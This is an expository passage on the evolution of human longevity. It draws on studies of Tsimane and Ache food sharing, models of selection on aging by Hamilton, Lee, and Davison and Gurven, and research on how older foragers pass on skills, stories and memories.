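Hooper and colleagues report that mothers in their later 60s and 70s received 474 calories a day from their adult children and gave about 50 to their grandchildren. Both figures are averages of the two oldest groups of women in the table. Adult children supplied less than a third of what these women received, and the women's husbands and children's spouses gave them more.

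Women over 60 received more food from these four kinds of relative than they gave them, while men of that age still gave more than they received. Hooper nevertheless found that from their 20s onward both sexes produced substantially more food than they ate, and the table leaves out food given to or received from siblings, more distant relatives and neighbors. The estimates are also rough. The two oldest groups of women included only 16 mothers and 12 wives, and wives in their 60s received 724 calories a day from their husbands, while husbands in their 60s gave their wives only 230. Some of those men may have had younger wives, but chance probably explains part of the difference.

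The records also leave out food processing. A woman who received a net 1,511 calories a day from these relatives would make up for this if her work freed them to forage for about two more hours a day, at the hunter-gatherer average of 729 calories per hour. Hooper and colleagues agree that researchers should count such work, but they argue against dividing the credit by hours alone. In their example, a surgeon can perform a heart transplant only if someone looks after her children, but the babysitter does not deserve equal credit, because the surgeon spent years learning to do the operation.

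### Testing Hamilton's rule

Young Tsimane families need food from others. According to Gurven and colleagues, the average family produced less than it ate until the parents were about 40, and 53 percent of the 195 families sampled had a deficit. These deficits made it possible to test Hamilton's rule, under which selection favors a gift when the recipient's gain in fitness (*b*), multiplied by the relatedness of giver and recipient (*r*), exceeds the giver's loss of fitness (*c*).

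The benefit *b* is large if the receiving family has many small children and produces little. The cost *c* is small if the giving family already has more than it can eat. Suppose a gift of fish has a benefit of 4 units for a family with five small children and a cost of 0.8 units for the older couple giving it. If their relatedness *r* is one quarter, *br* is 1, which is more than the cost, so selection favors the gift. If the couple still had children at home and the cost were 2, selection would not favor it. If the families were unrelated, *br* would be zero however hungry the children were. The rule therefore predicts that relatives will give food to needy families, and that need will matter more the closer the relatives are.

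Hooper and colleagues tested this on 3,279 pairs of families, each living in the same village. They calculated the net transfer from the older family to the younger one and fitted a statistical model. Leaving out terms for particular villages and families, the result was

*T* = 0.013 + 1.010*r* − 0.001*O* + 0.010*Y* − 1.465*rO* + 0.607*rY*

*T* is the net transfer, *O* is the older family's need and *Y* is the younger family's need, where need is consumption minus production. All three are measured in standard deviations from the average, and *r* is the average relatedness between members of the two families. For an old couple and a married child's family, *r* is one quarter, because the couple are related by one half to their child, by one quarter to each grandchild and not at all to the child's spouse.

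If the younger family's need rises by one standard deviation, the model predicts that it will receive 0.16 standard deviations more from the older family when their relatedness is ¼ (0.010 + 0.607 × ¼), but only 0.01 more when they are unrelated. When the older family's need rises by the same amount, its net giving falls by 0.37 if the families are related and by 0.001 if they are not. Need had no clear effect between unrelated families, but its effect grew with relatedness, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Among relatives, the older family's need had more than twice the effect of the younger family's, so gifts seem to have depended more on what the older family could spare than on what the younger one lacked.

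Calculating both need and transfers from the same production records could create a false correlation, because an error in a family's recorded production would affect both. The researchers therefore estimated need from the ages and sexes of family members, as in the equation above. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis with each family's measured production. Tsimane families usually live in clusters of close relatives, and the model has no term for distance within a village, so some of the apparent effect of kinship could come from living close together.

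In the model, food can also go from young to old. Usually the younger family is needier, so it receives more than it gives. But if an older couple still have many children at home and their grown son's family has few, the model predicts that the son's family will give more than it receives. An old person could therefore benefit from the same tendency that sends food to young families, if relatives have food to spare.

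### An old person without close kin

On average, an older family gave a net 150 calories a day to the family of a grown child and 113 to the family of a younger sibling. It gave 47 to the family of a more distant relative and 49 to an unrelated family. All four estimates have standard errors of around 90 calories, mostly because villages differed so much.

If a bad back stopped an old woman from gardening, the model predicts that her daughter's family would give her more food, but unrelated neighbors would give about the same as before. A woman with no close relatives in the village would therefore get almost no extra food, however needy she became.

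This prediction may be too pessimistic. Small gifts from many neighbors can add up, and the sample contained 2,115 pairs of unrelated families but only 157 that paired parents' families with their children's. The study measured need over more than a year, so it would miss short-term help that the recipient later returned. It did not analyze old people without kin separately, and there must have been very few of them.

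Help in emergencies followed a similar pattern, though. Gurven and colleagues asked 508 adults who had recently been bedridden by illness or injury about the help they received. Of these, 74 percent had received food from their spouse and 59 percent from their children, but only 1 percent from someone unrelated. After crops failed, 9 to 11 percent received help from unrelated people, depending on the crop. Since 99 percent of the sick had received food from somebody, neighbors may not have helped because relatives already were. The survey cannot show what neighbors would have done for someone with no relatives.

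### The Ache contrast

Among the Ache, the balance between older and younger families appears to be reversed. Hooper and colleagues cite data suggesting that young Ache families produced more than they ate, while families with parents in their 40s and 50s ate more than they produced. They suggest that this is because Ache women had fewer children early in life than Tsimane women, older Ache produced less than older Tsimane, or both. The second explanation is plausible, since food production starts to decline at a later age among people with gardens.

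An older family can be short of food even when the older adults produce more than they eat. Suppose an Ache man of 50 and his wife together produce 5,500 calories a day and eat 4,700, a surplus of 800. If their three teenage children together eat 5,400 and produce 1,500, the family is short by 3,100. Food from a younger family would then mainly help raise the children.

Hill and Hurtado (2009) calculate that in 1970, when the Ache still lived in the forest, only 69 percent of women and 54 percent of men had surviving dependent children. The other adults could give food to families that needed more than they produced. Hill and Hurtado suggest that these families might never repay the food, because such shortfalls come at predictable stages of life rather than from bad luck. In that case, the givers would be helpers rather than partners in an exchange.

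On an Ache reservation, however, people seem to have considered what others had given them. Allen-Arave, Gurven and Hill (2008) found in *Reciprocal altruism, rather than kin selection, maintains nepotistic food transfers on an Ache reservation* that households that produced little relative to their needs received more food, whether or not they were related to the giver. Households also tended to give more to those that gave more to them, and this tendency was stronger between relatives. People favored kin, but mainly those who had been generous to them rather than those who would gain most from the food. Hill and Hurtado likewise report that Ache men who shared more generously received more help when they were sick or injured.

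These findings conflict less with the Tsimane results than they seem to. If two Tsimane families each gave the other 300 calories a day, their net transfer would be zero, so an analysis of net transfers would miss the exchange. Hooper's 2011 dissertation found signs of reciprocity among the Tsimane alongside the gifts to kin. *Sociality, Hierarchy, Health* attributes the net flow from old to young within families to kinship and the exchanges between families to reciprocity.

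Allen-Arave and colleagues found that need affected food sharing between unrelated households among the Ache, while Hooper and colleagues found no clear effect in their study. The difference may be real, since the Ache are known for sharing widely, but the studies also analyzed need differently. Hooper and colleagues point out that the Ache study used the difference in need between two households, so it did not separate what the giver could spare from what the recipient lacked.

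The Ache results are more encouraging for an old person without close kin, because a needy household could expect food from unrelated people. But if gifts also depend on what the recipient has given, someone who can no longer produce a surplus has little new to give and must rely on others remembering earlier gifts.

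## How much late-life giving counts in natural selection

The food an old woman gave away could have helped long life to evolve only if it changed how many descendants she left. Biologists estimate this effect using the force of selection, which is how strongly natural selection acts on survival or fertility at a given age. The classical calculation counts only a person's own births, so survival after the last birth has no value in it. Newer calculations also count food given to others and express an old forager's work in the same unit as births.

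### Hamilton's calculation

W. D. Hamilton published the classical calculation in *The moulding of senescence by natural selection* (1966). He considered mutations that each raise the risk of death at one particular age. In a population of constant size, the harm that such a mutation does at age *x* is proportional to

*s*(*x*) = the sum of *l*(*y*) × *m*(*y*) over all ages *y* above *x*

where *l*(*y*) is the chance that a newborn girl survives to age *y*, and *m*(*y*) is the number of daughters she has at that age. The sum is the number of daughters she can expect to have after age *x*. It stays the same until the first birth, shrinks through the childbearing years and reaches zero at the last birth.

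Lee and Boe (2024), in *Sociality, Food Sharing, and the Evolution of Life Histories*, compare mutations that kill at three ages. A mutation that kills girls at 11 prevents all their births, so selection soon removes it. One that kills women at 35 prevents only the births still to come, and one that kills at 50 prevents none. Davison and Gurven estimate that a hunter-gatherer woman still has 37 percent of her direct contribution through births ahead of her at 30, and 8 percent at 40. New harmful mutations keep arising, and the number that persist is inversely proportional to the force of selection against them. Mutations that kill at 40 should therefore be about 12 times as common as those that kill at 11.

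A forager's yearly risk of death rises only from about 2 percent at 40 to about 4 percent shortly before 60. Hamilton's calculation, however, implies that women should die soon after their last birth, because nothing would remove mutations that act after menopause. Infants also die at much higher rates than older children, whereas the calculation predicts a low, level death rate from birth to maturity, because a girl has all her births ahead of her throughout those years.

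### Adding food still to be given

The demographer Ronald Lee offered an explanation for both problems in *Rethinking the evolutionary theory of aging* (2003). His theory counts the food that a person will still give to others as well as the children she will still have. The force of selection against death at age *a* is then proportional to

*w* × *F*(*a*) + (1 − *w*) × *T*(*a*)

*F*(*a*) is the share of lifetime births still to come at age *a*, and *T*(*a*) is the share of lifetime net transfers still to come, meaning what a person will give minus what she will receive. The weight *w* is 1 in a species that gives its young nothing after birth, which gives Hamilton's result. It is 0 if parents already have the number of children that best balances quantity against care, because feeding another child would then take enough food from the others to cancel the fitness gained from the extra birth.

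Suppose that before age 20 a woman receives 10 million more calories than she gives. She then gives a net 7 million between 20 and 50 and another 4 million between 50 and 70, and receives a net 1 million after 70. If we ignore the chance of early death, her lifetime transfers add up to zero.

| Age | Net calories still to give | Compared with age 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 10 million | 100% |
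| 50 | 3 million | 30% |
| 70 | −1 million | −10% |

If *w* is 0, selection for survival is 30 percent as strong at 50 as at 20, although a woman of 50 will have no more children. The same calculation explains why infants die so often. When a baby dies, its family can use the food it would have eaten to raise another child, but when a child of 12 dies, the family loses the food it gave that child over twelve years. After 70, selection turns slightly against survival, because the woman in the example will take more than she gives. At that age, a person's future net transfers are close to their residual value measured only in food.

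Lee used Ache data to predict death rates by age, and the prediction closely matched the actual rates. Lee (2014), in *Intergenerational Transfers, Social Arrangements, Life Histories, and the Elderly*, calls the agreement "quite striking" but partly a coincidence, since the transfer estimates are poor and food is only one of the ways older people help. The argument is also somewhat circular, because the calculation uses the ages at which people now have children and give food, which already depend on how long people live.

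In *Life history evolution and uninvadable mortality schedules*, Avila and Lehmann point out that models like Lee's also assume, usually implicitly, that giver and recipient are genetically identical, with a relatedness of 1. A grandmother shares only a quarter of her genes with a grandchild. Avila and Lehmann expect a more realistic relatedness to shrink the effect of transfers without reversing it, but nobody has yet solved the model that way. In their own model, which also assumes a relatedness of 1, a post-reproductive stage of life appears only when individuals can give each other food. But long life does not always require transfers. When the body took fewer resources to maintain, lifespans were nearly the same with and without them.

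### Sharing with everyone

Lee and Carl Boe have also simulated how death rates would evolve under different rules for sharing food. Their simulations follow 100,000 females, each of whom inherits her mother's genes plus occasional harmful mutations. How much a female eats affects her chance of giving birth and of dying. After 75,000 simulated years, Lee and Boe compared the death rates that had evolved under each rule.

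When the whole population pooled its food, almost no one lived long past menopause. Suppose a grandmother has a surplus of 500 calories a day. If she shares it among 100,000 people, each of her grandchildren gets 0.005 calories. They would eat just as well without her, so her living longer gives her genes no advantage. If she shares it with only four relatives, each gets 125 calories.

Davison and Gurven cite earlier simulations that had the same result: indiscriminate sharing lowered child deaths but did not select for life after menopause. Long lives did evolve in Kim and colleagues' simulation, where grandmothers would help any child, but in that simulation longer lives came with slower-growing children, whom mothers could not easily raise alone.

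Long life can evolve even when people share food beyond their close family. Lee and Boe also simulated groups of 8 to 25 members from several unrelated families, each of which kept half its food and pooled the rest. Many individuals in these groups lived past menopause, as they did when only close relatives shared. But in every version they died sooner than real foragers, who can expect about 21 more years at age 45. Food sharing, at least as Lee and Boe model it, probably accounts for only part of those years.

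The death rates after 45 also depended heavily on how likely an older female was to have an orphaned grandchild. An old person may therefore be most valuable as someone who can take over if a parent dies, and less valuable when others can do the same. Lee and Boe suggest that this is why death rates in old age were higher in the larger groups, which had more surviving elders to look after orphans.

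When groups compete for the same land, the winning sharing rule depends on how much childhood diet affects adult productivity. If diet had no effect, the groups with the widest sharing outgrew the others. Once a good childhood diet could raise adult production by about 30 percent, the narrowest groups won, each consisting of one female and her descendants. Food varied more between these families, and the luckiest raised very productive children, who then fed their own children well. Wide sharing therefore does not always benefit a group, even though it protects children whose mothers die.

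Lee and Cyrus Chu have also modeled a case in which food passes from younger to older generations. If a grandmother is relatively better at childcare than at foraging, she and her daughter can both leave more descendants when the grandmother looks after the children and the daughter brings her food. In the extreme case, the grandmother stops foraging and having children, and lives entirely on what her daughter gives her. Lee reports that something like this happens among the oldest foragers, while younger grandmothers may do more foraging than childcare. Selection can therefore favor an old woman's survival even when she takes more food than she produces.

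### How extra food changes births and deaths

Davison and Gurven's model uses measured production to estimate the value of the food older people provide. It starts with a group that pools everything its members produce and gives each person the same fraction of what he or she needs. The food ratio *E* is total production divided by total need. A camp that needs 20,000 calories a day and produces 18,000 has an *E* of 0.9, so everyone gets 90 percent of a full diet.

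The group's births and deaths then depend on a multiplier, *Z*:

*Z* = *E*(*γ* + 1) / (*E* + *γ*)

The curvature parameter *γ* determines how quickly a shortage of food does harm. Davison and Gurven multiply the birth rate on a full diet by *Z* and divide the death rate by it. If *γ* is 0.3 and *E* is 0.9, *Z* is 0.9 × 1.3 / 1.2, or 0.975.

| Food ratio | *Z* | Births compared with a full diet | Deaths compared with a full diet |
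|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.975 | 97.5% | 103% |
| 0.6 | 0.867 | 87% | 115% |

A small shortage does little harm, but each further loss of food does more, so extra food helps a hungry group more than a well-fed one. If an old woman adds 1,000 calories a day to the camp's food, *E* rises by 0.05. If *E* starts at 0.9, births rise by 1.3 percent and deaths fall by about as much. If it starts at 0.6, births rise and deaths fall by about 2.6 percent.

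Davison and Gurven find that horticulturalists' food contributes slightly less to fitness than hunter-gatherers' food does, although horticulturalists have larger surpluses. Horticulturalists already have lower death rates and more births early in adulthood, so additional food can do less to improve their survival and fertility.

To value food produced at a given age, Davison and Gurven calculate how much it raises *E*, how much that changes births and deaths at every age, and how much those changes speed up the group's growth. They then reduce the result by multiplying it by two factors. The first is the giver's average relatedness to the group, *r*, scaled so that a parent's relatedness to a child, one half, counts in full. The second is *k*, the probability that people follow the sharing rule and give in later life as others gave to them when they were young.

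### Late-life food measured in children

Davison and Gurven express the result as the number of extra children a woman would need to bear to make the same contribution. If *r* is 0.5 and *k* is 1, the food she produces between ages 50 and 80 is worth 3 to 5 children, depending on *γ*. If *r* is 0.2 and *k* is 0.5, it is worth 0.7 to 0.8 children.

The first estimate describes a group in which everyone is as closely related as full siblings and always shares. The second is much closer to real foragers. Average relatedness is nearly 0.2 among Agta and BaYaka people who regularly share food, but only 0.08 to 0.11 among all members of a residential group. If food went equally to everyone in such a group and *k* were still 0.5, the figure of 0.7 to 0.8 children would fall to about 0.4.

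Even the larger of these realistic estimates is smaller than the six or so children that a forager woman typically has. It also assumes that she lives to 80, and most foragers who reach 50 do not. The estimate of 3 to 5 may be high even if its assumptions hold. Davison and Gurven give a yearly rate of 0.04 to 0.06 daughters after 40, which over 30 years adds up to 2.4 to 3.6 children, counting both sons and daughters.

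Still, a contribution of less than one child could matter over many generations, because Hamilton's calculation gives zero for the same years. People over 50 are 11 percent of the model's hunter-gatherer population and make almost a quarter of the contribution through food. This share does not depend on *r* or *k* if each is constant across ages, because they then reduce everyone's contribution by the same proportion. The share is larger if older people are more closely related to the group than younger people are.

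In the model, the benefit is almost gone by about age 70. By then, hunter-gatherers' food production has fallen steeply, and most people born in the same years have died. Fewer relatives also need help, since the number of grandchildren under 15 peaks when a person is in their mid-sixties and then drops quickly. In a University of California article by Fernandez, Gurven says that elders are valuable "only up to a point" and that by their mid-seventies they use more resources than they provide.

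### Chimpanzee lives and forager food

Chimpanzees can find their own food by age 5, and adults produce little surplus. To separate the effects of food and lifespan, Davison and Gurven combined human birth and death rates with chimpanzee food production, and vice versa.

If individuals lived as long as human foragers but got their food as chimpanzees do, more would survive to old age, but they would have little food to give. Giving food would have the greatest effect of any combination if chimpanzees kept their own lifespan but got food as foragers do. Adults would have large surpluses, young chimpanzees would die often enough that better feeding would save many of them, and survivors would start to breed early. Selection would then favor longer lives, even though few of these chimpanzees would yet reach old age.

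Davison and Gurven conclude that our ancestors probably took up foods that need more skill before they evolved long lives. Longer lives then let skilled adults give more. The comparison makes this order plausible, but it does not test it against evidence from the past, and it assumes that chimpanzees would pool food reliably. They now share mostly with offspring, allies and mates. They also get only about 217 calories an hour, compared with 729 for hunter-gatherers, so a chimpanzee would have to work over 13 hours a day to produce as much as a forager who worked four. Sharing would therefore not have been enough without a change in what they ate and how they got it.

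### Food produced and food left over

The most important weakness in Davison and Gurven's estimate is that it counts all the food an older person produces, including what that person eats. They describe an age group's contribution as the fitness a population would lose if everyone of that age became unable to forage. Old people who could not forage would still eat, whereas if they died, the group would lose their production but would no longer have to feed them.

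Suppose the camp that produces 18,000 calories and needs 20,000 includes a woman of 60 who produces 2,800 calories a day and needs 2,000. *E* would fall from 0.9 to 0.76 if she stopped working, but only to 0.84 if she died. The drop is about two and a half times as large when she stops working.

The two measures have opposite signs for a woman of 72 who produces 1,500 calories and needs 1,900. *E* would fall to 0.825 if she stopped working, but it would rise to about 0.91 if she died, and everyone else would eat slightly better. The equivalents of 3 to 5 and 0.7 to 0.8 children therefore measure the value of an older woman's work to others who would feed her anyway. The value of keeping her alive, counting only food, must be lower. Lee's theory avoids this problem because it subtracts what people receive from what they give.

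The model counts all production, and a calorie raises *E* by the same amount whoever produces it. The share of the contribution that comes after 50 is therefore the same as the share of production after 50, 24 percent. This figure adds no information beyond the production data, which cover only women and depend heavily on high estimates for the Hadza.

### How hungry the group has to be

Researchers know little about how births and deaths respond to food in foraging populations, so Davison and Gurven tried a wide range of values for *γ*. At an *E* of 0.6, births are 6 percent below their level on a full diet if *γ* is 0.1, 13 percent below if it is 0.3, and 24 percent below if it is 0.9. They found the age pattern hardly changed across this range. This gives some confidence in the shape of the curve, but not in its height, which determines how many children the food is worth.

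The model's starting point is also extreme. Davison and Gurven assume that a fully fed hunter-gatherer population would grow by 3 percent a year, then reduce production until growth falls to 1 percent, the average for living foragers. For growth to slow that much with a generation of about 28 years, the number of surviving daughters per woman has to fall by over 40 percent. Lower births and higher deaths together produce a fall of that size when *Z* is about 0.7. With *γ* at 0.3, *Z* reaches 0.7 only when *E* is 0.35.

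No group could survive for long on about a third of the food it needs, so an *E* of 0.35 is hard to take literally. Starting that low also makes extra food look very valuable, because a small addition raises *Z* by more than three times as much at 0.35 as at 0.9. Infections, accidents and violence may be the main reasons real forager populations grow more slowly than 3 percent a year, and more food would prevent only some of those deaths. If so, the model overstates what older people's surplus could do.

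### Pooling and cooperation

The assumption that food is pooled equally probably makes the estimated benefit of late-life giving too low. Tsimane families give more to close relatives, and older people's food often goes to children, whose survival affects fitness more than that of older adults. Davison and Gurven note that favoring children would increase the benefit of transfers.

But the model assumes that people share and does not test whether sharing would last. Someone who eats from the pool and gives nothing might leave more descendants than someone who contributes. Reputation and punishment might prevent this, but the model includes neither. Lowering *k* reduces the benefits but does not explain why people keep cooperating.

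Davison and Gurven's formula also gives little weight to help between unrelated people. They write that loosely related groups gain substantially when cooperation is reliable, but the formula multiplies *r* by *k*, so if relatedness is close to zero, the benefit is too, however reliably people cooperate. The formula does not count the food an old man might get when he is ill from unrelated neighbors he has fed for years, even though that food would lengthen his life and let him help his own grandchildren.

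### Survival after 70

The estimates in children cover the years from 50 to 80, but there are few production data for people over 70. If the value of a woman's food stayed level until 80, a third of the total would come from her 70s. If production falls as steeply as Davison and Gurven believe, the share would be much smaller. Better data on people over 70 would therefore be more likely to lower the estimates than to raise them.

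Genetic evidence gives some independent support to the idea that selection continues late in life. Davison and Gurven cite a search of about 8 million genetic variants that found only two common ones with signs of harming survival at late ages. If selection did not act in old age, more such variants should have accumulated. The evidence does not identify what kept selection going, which might have been food from grandmothers, childcare, or men fathering children late in life, since most genes that affect survival occur in both sexes.

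Selection can also act against survival. Roper, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Inclusive fitness forces of selection in an age-structured population*, explain that when relatives compete for limited resources, a death can leave more for the others, so selection may favor a mutation that raises the risk of dying late in life. If food is all that a 75-year-old forager gives or takes, and he eats more than he produces, his death would benefit his relatives in this way. The pressure would be weak, because only a minority of those born live that long, and his relatives might also lose his childcare or advice. Davison and Gurven model teaching separately, but their figures for food leave out childcare, healing and the settling of disputes. If any of these helps his relatives more than the food he takes from them would, selection would still favor his survival.

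## What older foragers know and how they pass it on

An old forager who eats more than he produces may still be worth feeding for what he knows. Unlike food, information stays with the person who gives it, so a man who knows where fish gather after a flood can tell the whole camp and still know it himself. But the others don't need him for that information once he has told them, or if someone younger already knows it. His knowledge is therefore a reason to keep him alive only if it includes something useful that nobody else in the camp knows yet.

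How often that is true depends on the kind of knowledge. Foragers need practical skills, a mental map of land and water, and some memory of rare events such as droughts. They also keep stories, family histories and rituals. Researchers have measured skills and storytelling much better than the other kinds.

### Practical skills

For *Skill Ontogeny Among Tsimane Forager-Horticulturalists* (2015), Schniter, Gurven and colleagues surveyed 421 people aged 15 to 86 in eight villages. They asked about 92 skills, including hunting, planting, weaving, healing sick children and playing music, and analyzed 77 of them. For each skill they had, participants gave the age at which they could first do it unaided, rated how well they did it now, and named up to three experts.

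Tsimane learn most skills young. By age 20, women had acquired over 95 percent of the skills they reported and men over 90 percent, and nobody reported learning a new one after 40. People rated themselves most proficient between about 45 and 60, and others were most likely to name them as experts at those ages or later.

| Skills | Age by which 90% of women had learned them | Age by which 90% of men had | Ages at which others most often name women as experts | The same for men |
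|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food production | 15.0 | 16.4 | 36–77 | 63–72 |
| Chores and crafts | 15.8 | 18.3 | 59–77 | 55–86 |
| Childcare | 17.4 | 20.0 | 45–57 | 38–86 |
| Music and stories | 20.0 | 22.5 | 65–77 | 66–86 |

The peaks are uncertain, as the wide ranges in the last two columns show. Reputation is also a doubtful measure of ability. Men were most likely to be known as experts in food skills that need strength when they were 62 to 70, about three decades after the peak in hunting skill that Koster and colleagues found. People may call a man an expert because he knows how to hunt, even if he can no longer do it well. Schniter and colleagues also suggest that word of a person's skill spreads slowly, and that people may name elders out of respect. They warn against treating the survey as direct evidence of what older adults contribute.

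The survey gives better evidence of how people's range of skills changes. As people aged, a larger share of the skills they still had were difficult or needed little strength. The Tsimane also say that older people "know how to think" about work, meaning that they plan tasks well and organize the rest of the family. Food records don't count this planning.

In a later study of the same 421 people, *Cultural transmission vectors of essential knowledge and skills among Tsimane forager-farmers*, Schniter, Kaplan and Gurven (2023) examined whom people had learned from by asking who had taught, corrected, encouraged or discouraged them and whom they had watched. For traditional skills, parents accounted for 49 percent of the answers and other older relatives for 26 percent. Grandparents alone accounted for 9 percent, but their share was 16 percent for skills that seem to be dying out and 17 percent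 for stories, music and the interpretation of dreams.

Most of this teaching therefore comes from people who are not yet old. A Tsimane woman typically has about nine children, 2.6 years apart, the first at 18 and the last at about 39. She is 33 when her eldest turns 15 and 54 when her youngest does. The figure for grandparents is low partly because many had died before their grandchildren were old enough to learn. Even so, a family that lost its grandparents would still have the people who do most of the teaching.

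Full-time foragers may need old teachers even less for everyday skills. *The Life History of Learning Subsistence Skills among Hadza and BaYaka Foragers*, an interview study, reports that people knew how to do most tasks by 14 and did not learn harder tasks much later than easy ones. Children in these groups can watch most food production and join in. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, a review of ethnographic studies, concludes that children are competent foragers in many ways by the end of late childhood. But they learn the most complex skills, such as hunting big game and making tools with several parts, only at the end of childhood and in adulthood. Experienced elders therefore probably have more to teach young adult hunters than young children.

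### Where to find food and water

Knowledge of where to find food can go out of date quickly. *Transmission networks of long-term and short-term knowledge in a foraging society*, a study of a BaYaka community, compares how people pass on skills with how they share the locations of food. Skills mostly pass from experienced older people to younger ones, though children also learn from each other. Older and younger people tell each other where to find food, and young children share this news with people of all ages, so older people who rarely leave camp may depend on children for it.

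An older forager is more likely to have an advantage in knowing places that change little, such as a spring that still runs in dry years. Schniter and colleagues cite ethnography reporting that the Tsimane consult older people about hunting grounds, sacred places, plants and animals. The Tsimane often stay for long periods with relatives in distant villages, so an older person has probably seen more of the country. But the survey did not test whether older people's mental maps are more accurate, or how often anyone relies on them.

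Memory of this kind could last well into old age. Stieglitz, Beheim and colleagues studied how thinking changes with age among the Tsimane. They distinguish abilities such as reasoning and mental speed, which start to decline in early adulthood, from abilities such as vocabulary, which keep improving and remain strong late in life. Tsimane adults of all ages were good at listing the names of animals and fish. These tests give only indirect support, because naming a fish is much easier than remembering the way to a spring after forty years.

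### Memory of rare events

Old people should have their clearest advantage with events that happen only a few times in a lifetime. Suppose the usual waterholes dry up at random, on average once in thirty years, and people remember every drought since they were 10. A woman of 65 has about an 85 percent chance of remembering at least one, and a man of 45 has a 69 percent chance. The chance that she remembers a drought and he does not is only 15 percent.

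The chance of another drought in the next ten years is 29 percent. If she lives that long and the man is the next oldest person in camp, there is about a 4 percent chance that the camp will need a memory that only she has. If that memory would save five lives, that is an average of about 0.2 lives saved, which could easily justify feeding her. But if another woman in camp is 60, the 4 percent chance falls below 1 percent. This estimate depends heavily on how many lives the memory would save, which is unknown.

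Killer whales provide some of the best-known evidence that old animals' experience matters in bad years. Davison and Gurven report that females past reproductive age lead their offspring, and sometimes younger siblings or grandchildren, in foraging, especially when salmon are scarce. Grandmothers also generally improve their grandchildren's survival. We would expect this if old females remember where to find fish in poor years. But following an old female doesn't prove that she knows more than the others, and grandmothers might improve survival in some other way, such as by sharing food.

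The evidence from Asian elephants is less specific. Davison and Gurven cite research showing that daughters who live with their mothers have calves at shorter intervals, and that more of those calves survive. The grandmothers' memory could be one reason, but so could their help protecting or looking after calves. Unlike female killer whales, female Asian elephants do not live long after they stop reproducing, so the finding shows that older relatives can be useful but does not explain why women live so long after menopause.

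A whale presumably has to lead others to a feeding ground for them to learn where it is, so an old female that has survived the last bad years may be hard to replace. A woman, however, can describe a drought to her grandchildren decades before the next one, so language makes an old person's memory more useful to others but makes that person's survival less important.

### Stories, kinship and ritual

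Stories can preserve such memories beyond a single lifetime. Among the Tsimane, storytelling is the skill most clearly associated with old age. In the 2015 survey, only 5 percent of people aged 15 to 29 told stories, compared with 44 percent of those aged 60 and over. Between the same two age groups, the share who performed music rose from about 20 to 55 percent, and the share who interpreted dreams from 22 to 70 percent.

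In *Information transmission and the oral tradition* (Schniter, Wilcox and colleagues, 2018), only 54 of the 421 people said they knew any traditional stories. The researchers asked those 54 about 120 tales, and on average each person knew 32 and had told 21. In the simplest version of their statistical model, the number of stories a person knows doubles with each decade of age. The article gives the increase as 11 stories a decade, but that can be right only late in life, since the average across all 421 people was 3.5 stories.

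The tales often contain practical details. In one, the hero Dojity turns people into the canes and trees that the Tsimane use for bows and arrows, and turns a woman he has stolen into salt. Her waters become the salt springs that feed the Pachene River. In another, the Milky Way lines up with the Maniqui River when it is the right time to fish with poison. Schniter and colleagues judged that 116 of the 120 stories contained information about food production or social life. They cite Michelle Scalise Sugiyama's work on how stories and songs carry information about dangers, food and proper behavior.

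The figure of 116 shows what a listener could learn, but the categories are broad, and the researchers did not test whether people who had heard a story were better at finding salt or fish. People may also tell stories mainly because they enjoy them. The Tsimane usually tell them while visiting or around a family fire, when storytelling takes little time from anyone's work. Schniter and colleagues note that Polly Wiessner found a similar pattern of firelight storytelling among the !Kung. They also list Megan Biesele's book on !Kung folklore among the accounts that describe skilled storytellers and musicians as older adults or grandparents.

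Schniter and colleagues argue that storytelling is a specialty that people take up as they become less able to do other work. People with high ability across all skills did not tell a larger share of the stories they knew, as they should have if storytelling were just one more thing that capable people do well. Those who were better at stories and music than at other things did tell a larger share, but this effect was no longer statistically significant once the model included audience size. People with more younger relatives living nearby told a smaller share, which is the opposite of what the researchers predicted and fits poorly with the idea that elders tell stories mainly to help their descendants.

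Grandparents matter much more for stories than for most other skills. When the 54 people named those who had taught them stories, 38 percent of the 128 answers were grandparents and 23 or 30 percent were parents (the article gives both figures). The 2023 study's figure for grandparents is lower, at 17 percent, partly because it also covers music and dreams and counts people who encouraged or corrected the learner. The Yakutat Tlingit of Alaska also learned myths more from grandparents than from parents, but research on folktales among Arctic hunter-gatherers found that parents were the most common source.

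Family history and ritual may depend on old people even more than stories do, because children cannot learn them just by watching. *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge*, a study of Koygu hunter-gatherers and Nyangatom herders in Ethiopia, calls such abstract knowledge "opaque". A child can see how someone digs a root, but not who a dead great-grandfather's brothers were or why a ritual forbids certain foods. Tsimane elders are reputed to know family lines and past events better than others, but no survey has measured how much younger people would lose if those elders died.

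### When teaching is worth the time

Teaching can take time that a forager could spend getting food. In *The optimal timing of teaching and learning across the life course*, Gurven, Davison and Kraft (2020) model who should teach, and when. Their definition of teaching includes pointing, correcting mistakes, assigning chores and watching a child use a tool, as well as formal lessons. Some anthropologists who say that foragers rarely teach use a narrower definition.

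In the model, a person's food production is

*P* = *S*^*α* × *K*^*β*

where *S* is strength, *K* is skill, and the exponents *α* and *β* set how much each matters for a given task. Strength peaks in the mid-20s, and skill peaks late in adulthood. A teacher makes a pupil learn faster:

yearly gain in skill = usual gain × (1 + *θ* × teacher's skill × *l*)

Here *θ* is the boost to a pupil's learning speed from a fully skilled teacher who is always available, and *l* is the share of newborns who survive to the teacher's age. If *θ* is 1, such a teacher doubles the pupil's learning speed. While teaching, the teacher loses a share *φ* of his or her food production. Everyone is first a pupil and later a teacher, and teaching is worthwhile if it raises the total food a newborn can expect to produce over a lifetime.

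The example below compares teachers aged 40 and 65. It assumes that 40-year-olds have 90 percent of full skill and produce 5,000 calories a day, while 65-year-olds have full skill and produce 2,000. *θ* is 1 and *φ* is 0.2. For each percentage point of faster learning, the pupil gains 10 calories a day, a made-up figure, for ten years in his or her 20s.

| | Teacher of 40 | Teacher of 65 |
|---|---|---|
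| Share of newborns who live to that age | 40% | 20% |
| Increase in the pupil's learning speed | 36% | 20% |
| Extra food the pupil produces, calories a day | 360 | 200 |
| The same per newborn, if half live to their 20s | 180 | 100 |
| Food the teacher gives up, calories a day | 1,000 | 400 |
| The same per newborn | 400 | 80 |
| Balance per newborn | −220 | +20 |

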